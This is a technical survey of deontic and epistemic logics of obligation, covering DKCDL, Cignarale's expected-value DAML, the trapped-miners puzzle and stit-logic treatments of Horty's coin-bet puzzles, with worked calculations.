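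Suppose a hospital requires that if Sam is ill, Uma knows it, written as ¬q ∨ K_Uma q. This norm can make a difference to Ann, because her information cell may contain some worlds where Uma knows and others where she doesn't, and the norm ranks the first kind higher. But it can't give Uma a duty to find out. She considers the same worlds possible from every world in her own cell, so K_Uma q is either true throughout the cell or false throughout it. The formula ⊙_Uma(K_Uma q|⊤), which says that Uma ought to know that Sam is ill, is therefore true exactly when she already knows it.

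### From a conditional duty to an actual one

Factual detachment fails in DKCDL, as it does for Hansson's conditional: at w1 Sam is ill and ⊙_Uma(p|q) is true, but ⊙_Uma(p|⊤) is false until Uma hears the news. Knowledge of the fact is sufficient. Grossi and colleagues call this principle epistemic detachment:

(⊙_i(φ|ψ) ∧ K_iψ) → ⊙_i(φ|⊤)

The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose both premises are true at s. By the definition of knowledge, K_iψ means that ψ is true at every world in [s]_i.
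2. Discarding the worlds in [s]_i where ψ is false therefore discards nothing, so the best ψ-worlds in the cell are simply the best worlds in the cell.
3. By the first premise, φ is true in all of them. That is the truth condition of ⊙_i(φ|⊤).

Steps 1 and 2 don't involve φ, so the principle also holds in the other direction. If the agent knows ψ, her obligations given ψ are the same as her unconditional obligations.

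Agents in DKCDL also always know their own obligations: ⊙_i(φ|ψ) → K_i⊙_i(φ|ψ). If t is any world in [s]_i, then [t]_i is the same set as [s]_i, because i's relation is an equivalence relation. The ranking is also the same, so the best ψ-worlds are the same. Agent i therefore has the same obligations at every world she considers possible at s. By the same argument, agents know which obligations they lack. For example, before Ann's shout, Uma knows that she has no duty to treat Sam.

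It seems right that agents know their duties if duties are supposed to guide action, since nobody can act on an instruction that she has no means of working out. The duties of Pacuit and colleagues have the same property, because an agent who knows that an action is good also knows that she knows it. But the result also assumes that one fixed list of norms applies at every world, so every agent knows the list, and the model doesn't cover a doctor who has never read the hospital's rules. We could include her by making a rule conditional on a fact, "the rule is not in force, or the doctor complies". As long as she considered it possible that the rule was not in force, the best worlds in her cell would include some where it is not in force and she does not comply. She would then have no duty to comply, so ignorance of the law would always be an excuse, which courts generally reject.

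When people say "I don't know what I ought to do", they are usually asking what would be best given facts they have yet to learn, not expressing confusion about their own information. This requires another kind of obligation, one that depends on those facts.

### Four further kinds of obligation

Grossi and colleagues define four, and they illustrate them with a president during a world war. She knows about the war but not whether her country is involved. There are eight worlds. The following ranking, from best to worst, fits the verdicts in the paper:

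| Rank | World | What is true there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | The world is at peace |
| 2 | 7 | There is a war, and her country is not involved |
| 3 | 4 | Enemies invade by land and sea; she sends the army and the navy |
| 3 | 5 | Enemies invade by land only; she sends the army |
| 3 | 6 | Enemies invade by sea only; she sends the navy |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | Enemies invade by land and sea, by land only, or by sea only; she sends nobody |

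The president protects her civilians in all eight worlds. The actual world is 5, and her information cell contains worlds 1 to 7.

Her unconditional epistemic obligations come from the best world in that cell, world 7, so she ought to keep her country out of the war. Grossi and colleagues call these obligations absolute, but new information can remove them, unlike absolute obligations in Pacuit and colleagues' sense. She sends no army in world 7, so ⊙_i(¬A|⊤) is also true, where A stands for "she sends the army". If she learns of the invasion by land, the best remaining worlds are 4 and 5, so she ought to send the army.

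The paper notes only that she has no duty yet to send the army. It is much harder to accept that she has a duty *not* to send it, because six of the seven worlds she considers possible contain an invasion. The rule depends only on the best possibility, not on how likely she is to be wrong or how bad the consequences would be. The puzzle of the trapped miners exposes this weakness.

An ideal obligation is Hansson's ○(φ|ψ), which does not depend on the president's information. World 8 is the best world, so ideally there ought to be peace, even though the president knows that there isn't.

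The next two kinds need an information set, which contains the facts at a world that have already happened and that the agent could therefore learn. At world 5 the set has four members: there is a war, the country is involved, enemies have invaded by land, and they have not invaded by sea. The set excludes what the president does with her forces, because that is still up to her.

An agent i has a prima facie obligation that φ, written ⊙^P_i φ, if announcing at least one item in the information set would give the agent an unconditional obligation that φ. News of the land invasion would give her an unconditional obligation to send the army, so she has a prima facie obligation to send it. She also has a prima facie obligation not to send it, because telling her that there is a war, which she already knows, leaves world 7 at the top. Such conflicts are acceptable because other obligations may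 override a prima facie one. Grossi and colleagues also say that she has a prima facie obligation to send both the army and the navy, since she would have to send both if she knew of invasions by land and sea. Their definition does not support this, because it allows only true information and nobody has invaded by sea at world 5.

For an all-things-considered obligation, ⊙^A_i φ, the whole information set is announced at once. Only worlds 2 and 5 agree with all four facts, and 5 is better, so all things considered she ought to send the army and not the navy. She can't know this, because at world 6, which she also considers possible, she ought to send the navy and not the army. Under this definition, unlike the earlier ones, an agent may therefore not know what she ought to do.

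This definition requires separating past facts from open choices. If the information set also recorded that she sends no army, announcing all of it would leave only worlds where she sends none, and sending none would become obligatory. The model itself doesn't mark the difference, so the modeller has to supply it. In the logic of Pacuit and colleagues, the sequence of events would have supplied it.

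The last kind is the safe obligation, ⊙^S_i φ, which no true information can defeat. It has two conditions:

- φ is true at the actual world.
- If φ is true at a world in the agent's cell, it is also true at every world in the cell that is at least as good.

Suppose the agent learns something true from an announcement. The actual world s remains in the model, and because the ranking compares every pair of worlds, each of the best remaining worlds is at least as good as s. Since φ is true at s, the second condition implies that φ is true at all of these best worlds, so the agent still has an obligation that φ. This proof assumes that φ and the norms concern plain facts, as they do in the example. If they mention knowledge, the announcement might change their truth values.

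According to the paper, the president has a safe obligation to protect her civilians, but she meets the test for one only because she protects them in every world of the model. By the same test, she has a safe obligation that there be a war, because there is a war in all seven worlds of her cell. The first condition also has the strange consequence that agents in fact fulfil all their safe obligations, so a president who abandoned her civilians would have had no safe obligation to protect them.

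### Who has to do what

Before Ann's shout, the best worlds in Uma's cell are those where Sam is well, so ⊙_Uma(¬q|⊤) is true. The formula is better read as a statement about what ought to be the case: given what Uma knows, things are best if Sam is well. On this reading, the subscript in ⊙_Uma indicates whose information counts, not who has to act. Reading the formula as "Uma ought to see to it that Sam is not ill" would be absurd, since his falling ill was never up to her.

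The difference matters when several people hear the news, because they share one ranking and all know after the shout that Sam is ill. The formula ⊙_i(p|⊤) therefore becomes true for Uma, for the greengrocer across the road and for Sam himself. Uma's being a doctor has no effect on this. In the coin example, "the bet is on heads" is likewise one proposition for both players and doesn't specify whose bet it is. Pacuit and colleagues avoided this problem by allowing duties only for actions that the agent alone can perform.

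A related difficulty is that anything the agent knows counts as obligatory. If K_iφ is true, φ is true throughout i's cell, including its best worlds, so ⊙_i(φ|⊤) is true. It follows that after the shout Sam *ought* to be ill, and after the crash there ought to have been an accident. Dong and Roy (2021), in *Dynamic Logic of Legal Competences*, acknowledge the same defect in their logic, where a parking ticket implies that the driver ought to park without displaying her permit. They add that most preference-based accounts of conditional obligation share it. They suggest reading "given φ" as "after an announcement that φ". That would help with Moore sentences, which become false once announced, but "Sam is ill" stays true after it is announced, so it would still count as obligatory.

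The problem is worst when agents know what they themselves will do. If Uma has decided not to treat Sam, and so knows that she won't, he goes untreated in every world of her cell. The logic then implies that she has an obligation that he go untreated. DKCDL gives sensible results only if agents don't yet know what they will choose.

We could count φ as an obligation only if the agent still considers ¬φ possible. This would remove "Sam ought to be ill" and Uma's obligation to leave him untreated. But it would not restore her duty to treat him, or remove the claim, which holds before she hears the news, that he ought not to be ill. To deal with that claim, the logic needs a way to express what an agent does or can do, such as the operator "i sees to it that φ" in stit logic. Cignarale instead attaches obligations directly to actions.

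### Events that change the norms

In DKCDL, an order from a superior can't create a duty by adding a norm, because the list of norms is fixed. Other logics in the same tradition let events change the norms, as van Benthem, Grossi and Liu had already proposed for priority lists, which they regard as explicit laws. In Yamada's *Acts of Commanding and Changing Obligations*, each agent has links to the worlds that are permissible for her, and a command that φ deletes the addressee's links to worlds where φ is false. When your boss tells you to open the window, you can still turn on the air conditioner instead, but only worlds with an open window remain permissible. After a command that φ, φ is obligatory for the addressee, provided that φ does not mention her obligations or permissions. If your boss sends you to a conference in São Paulo and your political guru calls you to a demonstration in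 Tokyo on the same day, no links are left and everything becomes obligatory. Yamada proposes to avoid this by giving each authority its own set of links. Dong and Roy represent legal powers with product updates that re-rank the worlds. A parking officer who confirms that Ivy has parked without a permit makes it obligatory for her to pay a fine, and his superior can restore the old ranking. An agent can have such a power without having permission to use it. Under German law, for example, an agent whose client has set a limit of 500 euros can still bind the client to a purchase for 600, although he was not allowed to make it.

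Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, use no ranking. Unlocking a door directly creates an obligation to have it locked, which persists through later actions until someone locks it. A fixed list of norms can reproduce some of this. With the norm "nobody has ordered the window opened, or it is open", an order is an ordinary event that changes a fact, but the list then needs a norm for every order that anyone might give. In DKCDL, the addressee would also have to know about the order before she had the duty. The logics of Yamada, of Dong and Roy, and of Kalala and colleagues have no such condition, so a command or a parking ticket binds its addressee whether or not she has heard of it.

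## Choosing the action whose updated model has the highest expected value

In DKCDL, the president's duties depend only on the best world she considers possible, whereas Cignarale's Deontic Action Model Logic (DAML) takes into account every world in an agent's information cell. Each world has a number for how desirable it is, and an action's score is the average of these numbers over the worlds the agent would consider possible after the action. She ought to do an action if no other action open to her scores higher.

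### Where the scoring comes from

Cignarale takes this idea from the linguist Daniel Lassiter, who developed it in a 2011 dissertation and in the book *Graded Modality* (2017). On this view "ought" has a scale behind it, and the scale has the same form as expected utility in decision theory, with moral value in place of personal utility. The expected value of a proposition φ is

E(φ) = Σ V(w) × P(w|φ), summed over the worlds w where φ is true.

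V(w) is the value of world w, and P(w|φ) is the probability of w given φ. *Deontic Modals and Probabilities* (Cariani 2016) traces accounts of this kind back at least to Lou Goble in 1996. On one version, "you should do A" is true if A has a higher expected value than every relevant alternative.

Only the order of the values mattered for Pacuit and colleagues, but here the distances between them matter too. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, give the example of a driver at a blind intersection on a country road. Very probably no car is coming, but she still ought not to speed through. If the hazard were a mud puddle instead of a collision, the answer would be different, even with the same probabilities and the same ranking of outcomes.

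Cariani developed an expected-value account in 2009, but he now objects that such accounts build one theory of rational choice into the meaning of "should". Suppose John believes that people should always choose the option with the least bad worst case. Before a rescue mission, you must take either a red pill or a blue one. The right pill lets you save ten people, and the wrong one makes you faint and save nobody. The red pill is 99% likely to be right. John doesn't think you should take the red pill, because the worst case is the same for both. But he accepts the 99% probability and values lives, so an expected-value account implies that he does think you should take it.

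DAML cannot accommodate John's case either, since Cignarale intends every agent to know what the averages recommend. This is a less serious problem for a logic that defines one kind of ought than for a theory of what the English word "ought" means. Cignarale describes averaging as only one way to model attitudes to desirability and leaves the alternatives to later work.

### From a menu of actions to an ought

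The approach starts with a graded Kripke model, which is a Kripke model, normally with S5 relations, plus a function f that assigns a natural number to each world. All agents share these numbers. Excluding negative numbers is harmless because adding 1,000 to every world's number raises every average by 1,000 and leaves the comparisons unchanged.

In the earlier examples, an action model described one event that some agents might mistake for another. In DAML, it describes what Cignarale calls a decision point, the set of actions open to one agent at one moment. The set must contain at least two actions, and the agent can tell them apart. No action is marked as the one that actually takes place, because the agent is only working out what each would lead to. The logic does not cover simultaneous choices by several agents.

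To evaluate the expected-value ought O_i(U,α|φ) at a world w:

1. Form the product M ⊗ U. Each new world (v, α) keeps the value of v.
2. Start from (w, α) and collect the worlds that agent i considers possible there. Since i can tell her actions apart, these all have the form (v, α).
3. Add up their values and divide by the number of worlds.
4. Do the same for every other action in U.
5. O_i(U,α|φ) is true if ⟨U,α⟩φ is true at w and no other action has a higher average than α.

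The worlds collected in step 2 form what Cignarale calls an agent-based action-generated submodel, which is i's information cell after α. The plain action-generated submodel also includes worlds reachable from (w, α) through other agents' relations. The average is defined only if the cell is finite.

By these definitions, the average in step 3 is Lassiter's expected value of α's precondition, calculated inside i's cell with every world equally probable. The product update discards the worlds where the precondition is false, as does conditioning on the precondition in his formula.

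In the examples below φ is ⊤, so the question is simply what the agent ought to do.

### Ten miners and two shafts

Cignarale's main test is a puzzle from Kolodny and MacFarlane. They found it in unpublished work by Derek Parfit, who credits Donald Regan. Ten miners are trapped, all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Flood water is coming, and there are only enough sandbags to block one shaft. If the rescuers block the shaft with the miners in it, all ten live. If they block the other one, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and only the lowest miner drowns.

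DAML treats the rescuers as one agent. Its model has six worlds, one for each combination of where the miners are (A or B) and how many survive (ten, nine or none). A world's value is the number of survivors. The rescuer considers all six worlds possible. The precondition of blocking A is "the miners are in A and ten survive, or they are in B and none survive". The precondition of blocking B is the same with A and B swapped, and the precondition of blocking neither is "nine survive".

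| Action | Worlds it leaves | Average | Average if the miners are known to be in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | in A, 10 survive; in B, 0 survive | (10 + 0)/2 = 5 | 10 |
| Block B | in A, 0 survive; in B, 10 survive | (0 + 10)/2 = 5 | 0 |
| Block neither | in A, 9 survive; in B, 9 survive | (9 + 9)/2 = 9 | 9 |

Cignarale states only that blocking neither shaft scores highest and that the other two actions tie; the figures in the table are calculated from his definitions. Because blocking neither scores highest, it is what the rescuer ought to do. Kolodny and MacFarlane regard this answer as obvious and think most moral theories would support it. The case is hard because the rescuer knows that blocking neither is not the best action given all the facts, since blocking the shaft the miners are in would save one more. A rule like that of Pacuit and colleagues, which requires an action to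 be best in every possible situation, can never select it.

Now suppose a lookout reports that the miners are in shaft A. We can model the lookout as another agent with a menu of two actions, reporting this (with the precondition that it is true) and staying silent. The report eliminates the three worlds with the miners in B, and each of the rescuer's actions then leaves exactly one world. The last column of the table gives the new scores, again calculated from the definitions. The rescuer now ought to block A and no longer ought to leave both shafts open. If N is the lookout's menu, we can write the new obligation as ⟨N, report⟩O_i(U, block A|⊤), which is false if we remove ⟨N, report⟩.

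So learning one true fact removes one duty and creates another. This can happen because these duties depend on expected value, and an average can rise or fall when a world is eliminated. Absolute duties, as Pacuit and colleagues define them, can never be lost in this way.

### Why the outcomes are in the model from the start

"Ten survive" is an odd precondition for blocking a shaft, where a normal one would be having enough sandbags. Cignarale acknowledges that his preconditions do more than state when an action is possible. They also select the worlds that the action would lead to. He says he kept the name to stay in line with the literature.

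Because DAML has no postconditions, it needs a separate world for each combination of location and action before anybody has acted. With postconditions, two worlds would be enough, one for each shaft, and blocking A would change the number of survivors. In DAML, however, a new world inherits the value of the old one. If there were only two worlds to start with, all three actions would produce the same two values and score the same. Two shafts and three actions therefore require six worlds. By the same method, ten shafts, with the choice of blocking any one or none, would require 110. Grossi and colleagues avoid this by recomputing the ranking.

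The method also relies on the modeller to include the right outcomes. The rescuer learns nothing about where the miners are by blocking A, but only because the model contains one outcome of blocking A for each location. If the modeller left out the world where the miners are in B and nobody survives, blocking A would leave a single world and score 10. The rescuer could then find out where the miners are by choosing to block A.

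The rescuer also cannot already know what she is going to do. If she knew that she would block one of the shafts, she would rule out every world where nine survive, so blocking neither would leave her with no worlds to average. Cignarale excludes such cases by requiring that no action on the menu leads to an empty model. DKCDL had a similar limitation.

### A problem with the world of evaluation

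Selecting outcomes by precondition causes a problem in step 5, because ⟨U,α⟩φ is true at w only if α's precondition is true at w. At the world where the miners are in A and ten survive, "nine survive" is false, so blocking neither is impossible. Read literally, the definition then makes it false at that world that the rescuer ought to block neither, although that action has the highest average. She would have this duty only at the two worlds where nine survive, which are the worlds where she does block neither, and she would never know that she has it.

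That is clearly not what Cignarale intends. He holds that an ought is true at every world of the agent's cell or at none, so he drops the world of evaluation from his notation, although the definition still uses it. He also remarks that the world of evaluation need not be the actual one, since which world is actual depends on what the agent does.

A small repair gives the intended verdicts when φ is ⊤. We can require the agent to consider possible at least one world where α's precondition is true, instead of requiring the precondition to be true at w, and build the submodel from any such world. The choice of world doesn't matter because the agent can't tell them apart. The ought then depends only on the averages, as the calculations here assume. For other conditions φ, we would also have to decide whether φ must hold in some or all of the resulting worlds.

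### Ties

Step 5 requires only that no other action scores *higher*. If two actions share the top score, the agent ought to do each of them, even if she can't do both. If the rescuer had been forced to block one of the shafts, each choice would have averaged 5, so under DAML she would have been obliged to block A and also obliged to block B.

Cignarale accepts this, on the ground that conflicting obligations are an expected feature of deontic logics. But a tie isn't a moral dilemma, because an agent may do either of two equally good actions. DAML is also an exception among expected-value accounts. According to Cariani, on all those he knows, when two incompatible options have the same expected value, neither is exactly what you should do.

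The doctor's case gives a worse result. Suppose we build a DAML model from the four values that Pacuit and colleagues assign. Treating Sam has value 1 whether or not he is ill, while leaving him alone has value 0 if he is ill and 2 if he is not. Before Ann's visit, both actions average 1, so under DAML Uma has a duty to treat a neighbour she has no reason to think is ill and also a duty to leave him alone. After the visit, treating him scores 1 and leaving him alone scores 0, so only the duty to treat him remains.

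We could require α to score strictly higher than every other action. Uma would then have no duty of either kind until Ann arrives. The original condition, under which a tie is enough, would define permission, for which DAML has no operator so far. But under the stricter condition some menus would contain no obligatory action, whereas under Cignarale's there is always at least one.

### Copying worlds

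Uma's tie also depends on the assumption that Sam is equally likely to be ill or well. Nothing in the story supports this. It comes from giving each world in the cell the same weight, and those weights depend on how many worlds the modeller happens to include.

Take the miners again, and replace each world where they are in A with ten identical copies. The rescuer considers all the copies possible, so she knows exactly what she knew before. The scores, worked from the definitions, are now:

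- Block A: ten worlds with a value of 10 and one with a value of 0, which gives 100/11, or about 9.09.
- Block B: ten worlds with a value of 0 and one with a value of 10, which gives 10/11, or about 0.91.
- Block neither: eleven worlds with a value of 9, which gives 9.

The rescuer now ought to block shaft A, at the risk of drowning ten people, although she has learned nothing. This result requires at least ten copies, because with nine, blocking A scores 90/10 = 9 and only ties.

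Two models are bisimilar if their worlds can be matched so that matched worlds agree on the basic facts and, for every world an agent considers possible at one, she considers a matching world possible at the other. Matched worlds satisfy the same formulas about facts, knowledge and the effects of events. The original model and the one with copies are bisimilar, even if we also require matched worlds to have the same value. DAML's ought can therefore differ between two situations that epistemic logic cannot distinguish.

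Even if we treat exact copies as a modeller's mistake and ban them by always using the smallest bisimilar model, the problem remains. Suppose shaft A has ten ledges where the miners might be sitting and shaft B has only one. If we include a proposition for each ledge, each world with the miners in A becomes ten. These worlds aren't copies, and nothing in DAML forbids them. The scores are the same as before, so the rescuer's duty depends on whether we include the ledges in the model.

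Ordinary updates can have this effect too. Suppose that if the miners are in A, the mine's foreman can either tell his deputy so in private or say nothing, and that if they are in B, he can only say nothing. The rescuer can't tell which he does. The product update splits each world where the miners are in A into one where he spoke and one where he didn't, but leaves only one copy of each world where they are in B. Blocking A now averages (10 + 10 + 0)/3, or about 6.67, up from 5. After four such opportunities there are sixteen worlds for each original one with the miners in A, so blocking A scores 160/17, or about 9.41, and the rescuer ought to block A because the foreman might have spoken to his deputy without her hearing.

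### Adding probabilities

The obvious remedy is to give worlds explicit probabilities, so that copies of a world split the original's probability between them. If the miners are as likely to be in A as in B, each of ten copies gets a tenth of the original's probability, and blocking A scores 5 however many copies there are. If the miners are in A with probability p, blocking A scores 10p and blocking B scores 10(1 − p). Blocking A beats blocking neither when p is above 0.9. The ten copies made blocking A come out best because they effectively raised p to 10/11.

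Dynamic epistemic logic already has a suitable update. van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi (2008), in *Dynamic Update with Probabilities*, separate three kinds of probability:

- the prior probability that the agent gives to each world;
- the occurrence probability of each event, which is how likely the event is in a given kind of world;
- the observation probability, which is how likely the agent thinks it is that this event, and not another, is the one she has just observed.

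The new weight of a pair (v, e) is the product of the prior probability of v, the occurrence probability of e at v and the observation probability of e. Dividing each weight by the total gives the new probabilities. The paper's example is a hypochondriac who has read about a disease that affects one person in 100,000. It causes a swollen gland in 97% of cases, and people without the disease never have the swelling. He feels his gland and can't decide whether it is swollen, so he gives each possibility 50%. The rule correctly leaves his probability of having the disease at one in 100,000, because he has learned nothing.

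Under the same rule, the foreman's whispers do not affect the rescuer's beliefs about where the miners are. If the miners are in A, the foreman speaks with some probability q and stays silent with probability 1 − q. The old world's weight is split between two new worlds in that proportion. Because the rescuer notices nothing either way, both events have the same observation probability, and the probability that the miners are in A remains one half.

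This example, with invented numbers, uses all three kinds of probability. A sensor lights one of two lamps, A or B, and lights the correct one 95% of the time. The prior probability that the miners are in each shaft is 0.5. If the rescuer clearly sees lamp A lit, the probability that the miners are in A rises to 0.95. Blocking A then scores 9.5, and she ought to do it. But if smoke leaves her only 80% sure that the lit lamp is A, the weight for shaft A is 0.5 × (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2) = 0.385, and the weight for shaft B is 0.5 × (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.115. The probability of A is therefore 0.385/0.5 = 0.77, so blocking A scores 7.7 and she ought to block neither shaft.

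Probabilities also let duties depend on the stakes, which the default duties of Pacuit and colleagues could not do. In their allergy case, with the illustrative values used earlier and equal weights, the usual drug, d, averages 5 and the alternative, d′, scores 8, so Uma ought to give d′ however rare the allergy is. With probabilities as weights, if one patient in a hundred is allergic, d scores 9.9 and she ought to give d. If d kills allergic patients, an outcome valued at −1,000, it scores 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, and she ought to give d′.

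Cariani reports that Kolodny and MacFarlane represent information as a set of known facts, without probabilities, because they think two agents who know the same things always have the same duties. On their view, a rescuer who is 99% sure that the miners are in A must know something that makes it so likely, such as a sensor reading. Cariani replies that even if the known facts determine the probabilities, a theory may still need to use the probabilities, much as chemistry remains useful if physical facts determine the chemical ones. The case for using probabilities is stronger in DAML because it already averages, so it has probabilities even if they are not explicit. At present, they are set by the number of worlds.

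Cignarale states the assumption that all worlds are equally possible and lists explicit probabilities as future work. Much of the language he would need already exists in the work of van Benthem and colleagues, who allow formulas that compare weighted sums of probabilities with a number. One such formula, 10 × P_i(the miners are in A) ≥ 9, expresses "blocking A is at least as good as blocking neither". Their update also respects a probabilistic version of bisimulation due to Kooi.

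One difficulty is specific to DAML, whose worlds include the outcomes of the agent's own choice. Assigning a probability to every world would therefore also assign one to her blocking A. This is harmless if her choice is independent of where the miners are, because the probability of the choice cancels out when we condition on it. But suppose she thinks she is more likely to block A if the miners are there, perhaps because she trusts her hunches. Conditioning on the choice then treats it as evidence about their location, and the expected value of blocking A comes out too high. Cariani notes that an expected-value semantics could instead use a notion of expected value closer to that of causal decision theorists. In DAML, that would mean first assigning probabilities to the facts the agent can't influence, then adding the outcomes of each action.

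## The same choices under four rules

So far, this report has covered three rules for deriving duties from values and ignorance. Pacuit and colleagues require the agent to know that an action is good, Grossi and colleagues look at the best worlds in her information cell, and Cignarale looks for the highest average. A fourth rule comes from stit logic. The rules give different answers for the miners, and also for three simple bets on a hidden coin.

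### Seeing to it

Stit logic is a logic of agency whose basic formula, [i]φ, means "agent i sees to it that φ". It models time as a tree that branches towards the future, so each moment has only one past. A moment is a point in the tree, and a history is one complete path through it. An agent's options at a moment divide the histories through that moment into groups, one for each option. Choosing an option narrows the possible histories to one group, but doesn't settle which of them comes about. [i]φ is true if φ holds on every history in the group that i chooses. If Uma treats Sam and he may or may not recover, she sees to it that he gets treatment but not that he recovers.

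John Horty added duties to this framework in a book of 2001. The simple version that Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, start from has four steps:

1. Give every history a number, its value.
2. One option is at least as good as another if each of its histories has at least the value of each history in the other.
3. An option is optimal if no other option is strictly better.
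4. The agent ought to see to it that φ if φ holds on every history of every optimal option.

Nothing here depends on what the agent knows. Horty devised three puzzles to show that we go wrong if we add this dependence by putting K_i in front of his ought, much as Pacuit and colleagues put it in front of G.

### Three bets on a hidden coin

Somebody places a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, and hides it from a gambler. The gambler can bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. A correct bet pays €10 and a wrong one pays nothing. Refraining pays €5 in the first puzzle, €10 in the second and nothing in the third.

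In the first puzzle, the only optimal option is to bet on heads if the coin shows heads and on tails if it shows tails. Both bets are gambles, so "she ought to gamble" is true whichever way the coin lies, and she knows it. But gambling may leave her with nothing, when she could have had €5 for certain.

In the second puzzle she should obviously refrain, since that guarantees the top prize. But if the coin shows heads, betting on heads also pays €10, so both options are optimal and she has no duty to refrain. The same goes for tails, so she can't know that she ought to refrain, because it isn't true in either case.

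In the third, a winning bet is the only optimal option at either moment. The gambler therefore knows that she ought to win, but this does not help her choose a bet, because she does not know which one will win. Although her duty seems to violate the principle that "ought" implies "can", it satisfies all ten readings of the principle that van Berkel and Lyon (2020) formalise in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, since none of them refers to knowledge. The strictest about ability requires that the agent have one option that guarantees the result and another that prevents it. The gambler has both, because one of the two bets is sure to win and the other is sure to lose.

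The older theory would have handled all three puzzles if the other player had placed the coin just as the gambler bet. In the full version of the theory, Horty compares options separately for each combination of choices that other agents make at the same moment. Refraining in the second puzzle would then pay €10 whichever way the other player placed the coin, while each bet would pay €10 for one placement and nothing for the other, so the gambler ought to refrain. If the coin is already on the table, its position is a settled fact and the theory no longer compares the options for each placement, although the gambler knows no more about it than in the simultaneous case.

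### Action types and subjective oughts

Horty thinks the older logic lacks action types. An action token is one particular performance, such as opening my bedroom window at 8 a.m. on Monday, and a type is the general pattern, such as opening a window. The older logic treats betting on heads when the coin shows heads and betting on heads when it shows tails as two unrelated sets of histories. *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit 2017) adds types to the theory, so that one type can have different results at moments the agent can't tell apart. Once the theory also has an operator for what the agent *knowingly* sees to, the gambler no longer has a duty to gamble in the first puzzle or to win in the third, and she ought to refrain in the second.

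Ramírez Abarca and Broersen accept these verdicts but object to what Horty's theory requires to reach them. Horty's agents can be uncertain about which moment they are at, but can't know which action they are performing. Moments that an agent can't tell apart must also offer the same action types, and expressing this requirement takes infinitely many axioms because the language has no general way to mention types. *Doing Without Action Types* presents a version of epistemic stit logic without types that can still simulate the analyses that use them.

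The alternative for duties first appeared in an extended abstract by Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*. They keep Horty's ought as the objective one and add a subjective ought. Their agents know what they are doing: a gambler who bets on heads can't tell whether the coin shows heads or tails, but can tell that she is betting on heads. This links her bet at one moment with the same bet at the other, which was the job of the types. Subjective dominance then compares options across all the moments she considers possible:

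- One option is at least as good as another if it is at least as good at every one of those moments.
- It is strictly better if, in addition, the reverse comparison fails.
- She subjectively ought to see to it that φ if φ holds, at every such moment, after every option that no other option strictly beats.

Unknown facts about the past now work like the simultaneous choices of other players. We can write each option as a pair of payoffs, the first for heads and the second for tails. Betting on heads is (10, 0) and betting on tails is (0, 10). In the first puzzle, refraining is (5, 5). None of the three pairs beats another, so she has no duty to gamble or to refrain. In the second puzzle, refraining is (10, 10), which beats both bets.

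In the third, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen list all three options as undominated. By their own definition that is a mistake, because refraining is (0, 0), which is never better than a bet and sometimes worse. Only the two bets survive. Their conclusion still stands: neither bet wins for certain, so she has no subjective duty to win. But the correction gives her a subjective duty to gamble, which seems right, since she has nothing to lose. (In the 2018 version of the third puzzle she cannot refrain, so the question doesn't arise.)

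### One gamble, four sure payoffs

The miners case has the same structure as the coin bet, with a sure payoff of 9. Blocking shaft A saves 10 miners if they are in A and 0 if they are in B. Blocking B does the reverse, and blocking neither saves 9 in either case. The table lists the four cases in order of sure payoff, with each verdict worked out from the definitions.

| Case | Sure payoff | Known goodness, K_iG | Best worlds in the cell, ⊙_i | Subjective dominance | Highest average, O_i |
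|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third bet | 0 | no duty | gamble | gamble | bet on heads *and* bet on tails (5 each, against 0) |
| First bet | 5 | no duty | gamble | no duty | all three options (5 each) |
| Miners | 9 | no duty | block one shaft or the other | no duty | block neither (9, against 5 each) |
| Second bet | 10 | no duty | no duty to gamble or to refrain | refrain | refrain (10, against 5 each) |

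The first column is empty because no single action is best in both situations. Even in the second bet, refraining is not good in Pacuit and colleagues' sense, because some of the best continuations contain a winning bet instead. Their G applies only to single actions. If we counted "gamble" and "block a shaft" as actions, the first column would be identical to the second, including the bad advice about the mine.

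Under ⊙_i, the best worlds are those with a payoff of 10. As long as the sure payoff is below 10, the agent takes a risk and chooses correctly in all of these worlds, so the agent has a duty to take a risk but no duty to take either particular one. This would hold even if refraining paid €9.99. This rule gives the same results here as putting K_i in front of Horty's objective ought, because the best possible result is 10 in both situations. The two rules can differ when one situation is better than the other to begin with, as when Sam is well.

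Requiring that duties be things one can knowingly do would only partly fix ⊙_i. Kolodny and MacFarlane sketch such a requirement in a footnote, on which something is obligatory only if some specific action, done knowingly, would guarantee it. This removes the duties to win the bet and to save all ten miners, but not the duty to block a shaft, because the rescuers can knowingly do that.

Subjective dominance gives no bad advice in these cases, but it gives little advice at all. It recommends gambling only when the sure payoff is 0 and refraining only when it is 10. It treats all payoffs in between alike, so under this rule a rescuer who could save nine miners for certain would have no more reason to do so than one who could save one.

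Still, the few recommendations that dominance makes hold up when payoffs are averaged. A dominated option never does better than the option that dominates it and does worse in at least one situation, so its average is lower whatever the probabilities are, provided that each situation has some probability and that this doesn't depend on the agent's choice. Averaging can therefore be seen as a way to choose when dominance doesn't decide. It switches from gambling to refraining when the sure payoff passes 5, and it is the only one of the four rules that gives the answer about the mine that Kolodny and MacFarlane take to be obvious. However, it needs numerical payoffs and equal weights for the situations.

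### Ties

Ties are the remaining problem in the last column. In the first bet, Cignarale's gambler has three duties and can fulfil only one, so she must break two. A court that judged her by these duties would find her at fault whether she bet on heads, bet on tails or went home.

Stit logic treats a tie differently, because φ is obligatory only if it follows from *every* optimal option. In the third bet, the two sides tie, so she ought to gamble but may choose either side. If we apply the same condition to the averages in the first bet, all three options tie and she may choose any of them. The condition also applies to the case of Uma and the ambulance, which the definitions of Pacuit and colleagues couldn't express. If treating Sam and calling an ambulance are equally good and better than doing nothing, she ought to do one or the other, but has no duty to do either in particular.

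It follows that one agent's duties never conflict in Horty's theory. Under the axioms that Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give for his ought, an agent who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and she can do whatever she ought to do. A moral dilemma normally involves two conflicting standards, like those of the boss and the political guru in Yamada's example, whereas a tie involves only one. This is a reply to anyone who believes in real moral dilemmas and so may find the theory too simple.

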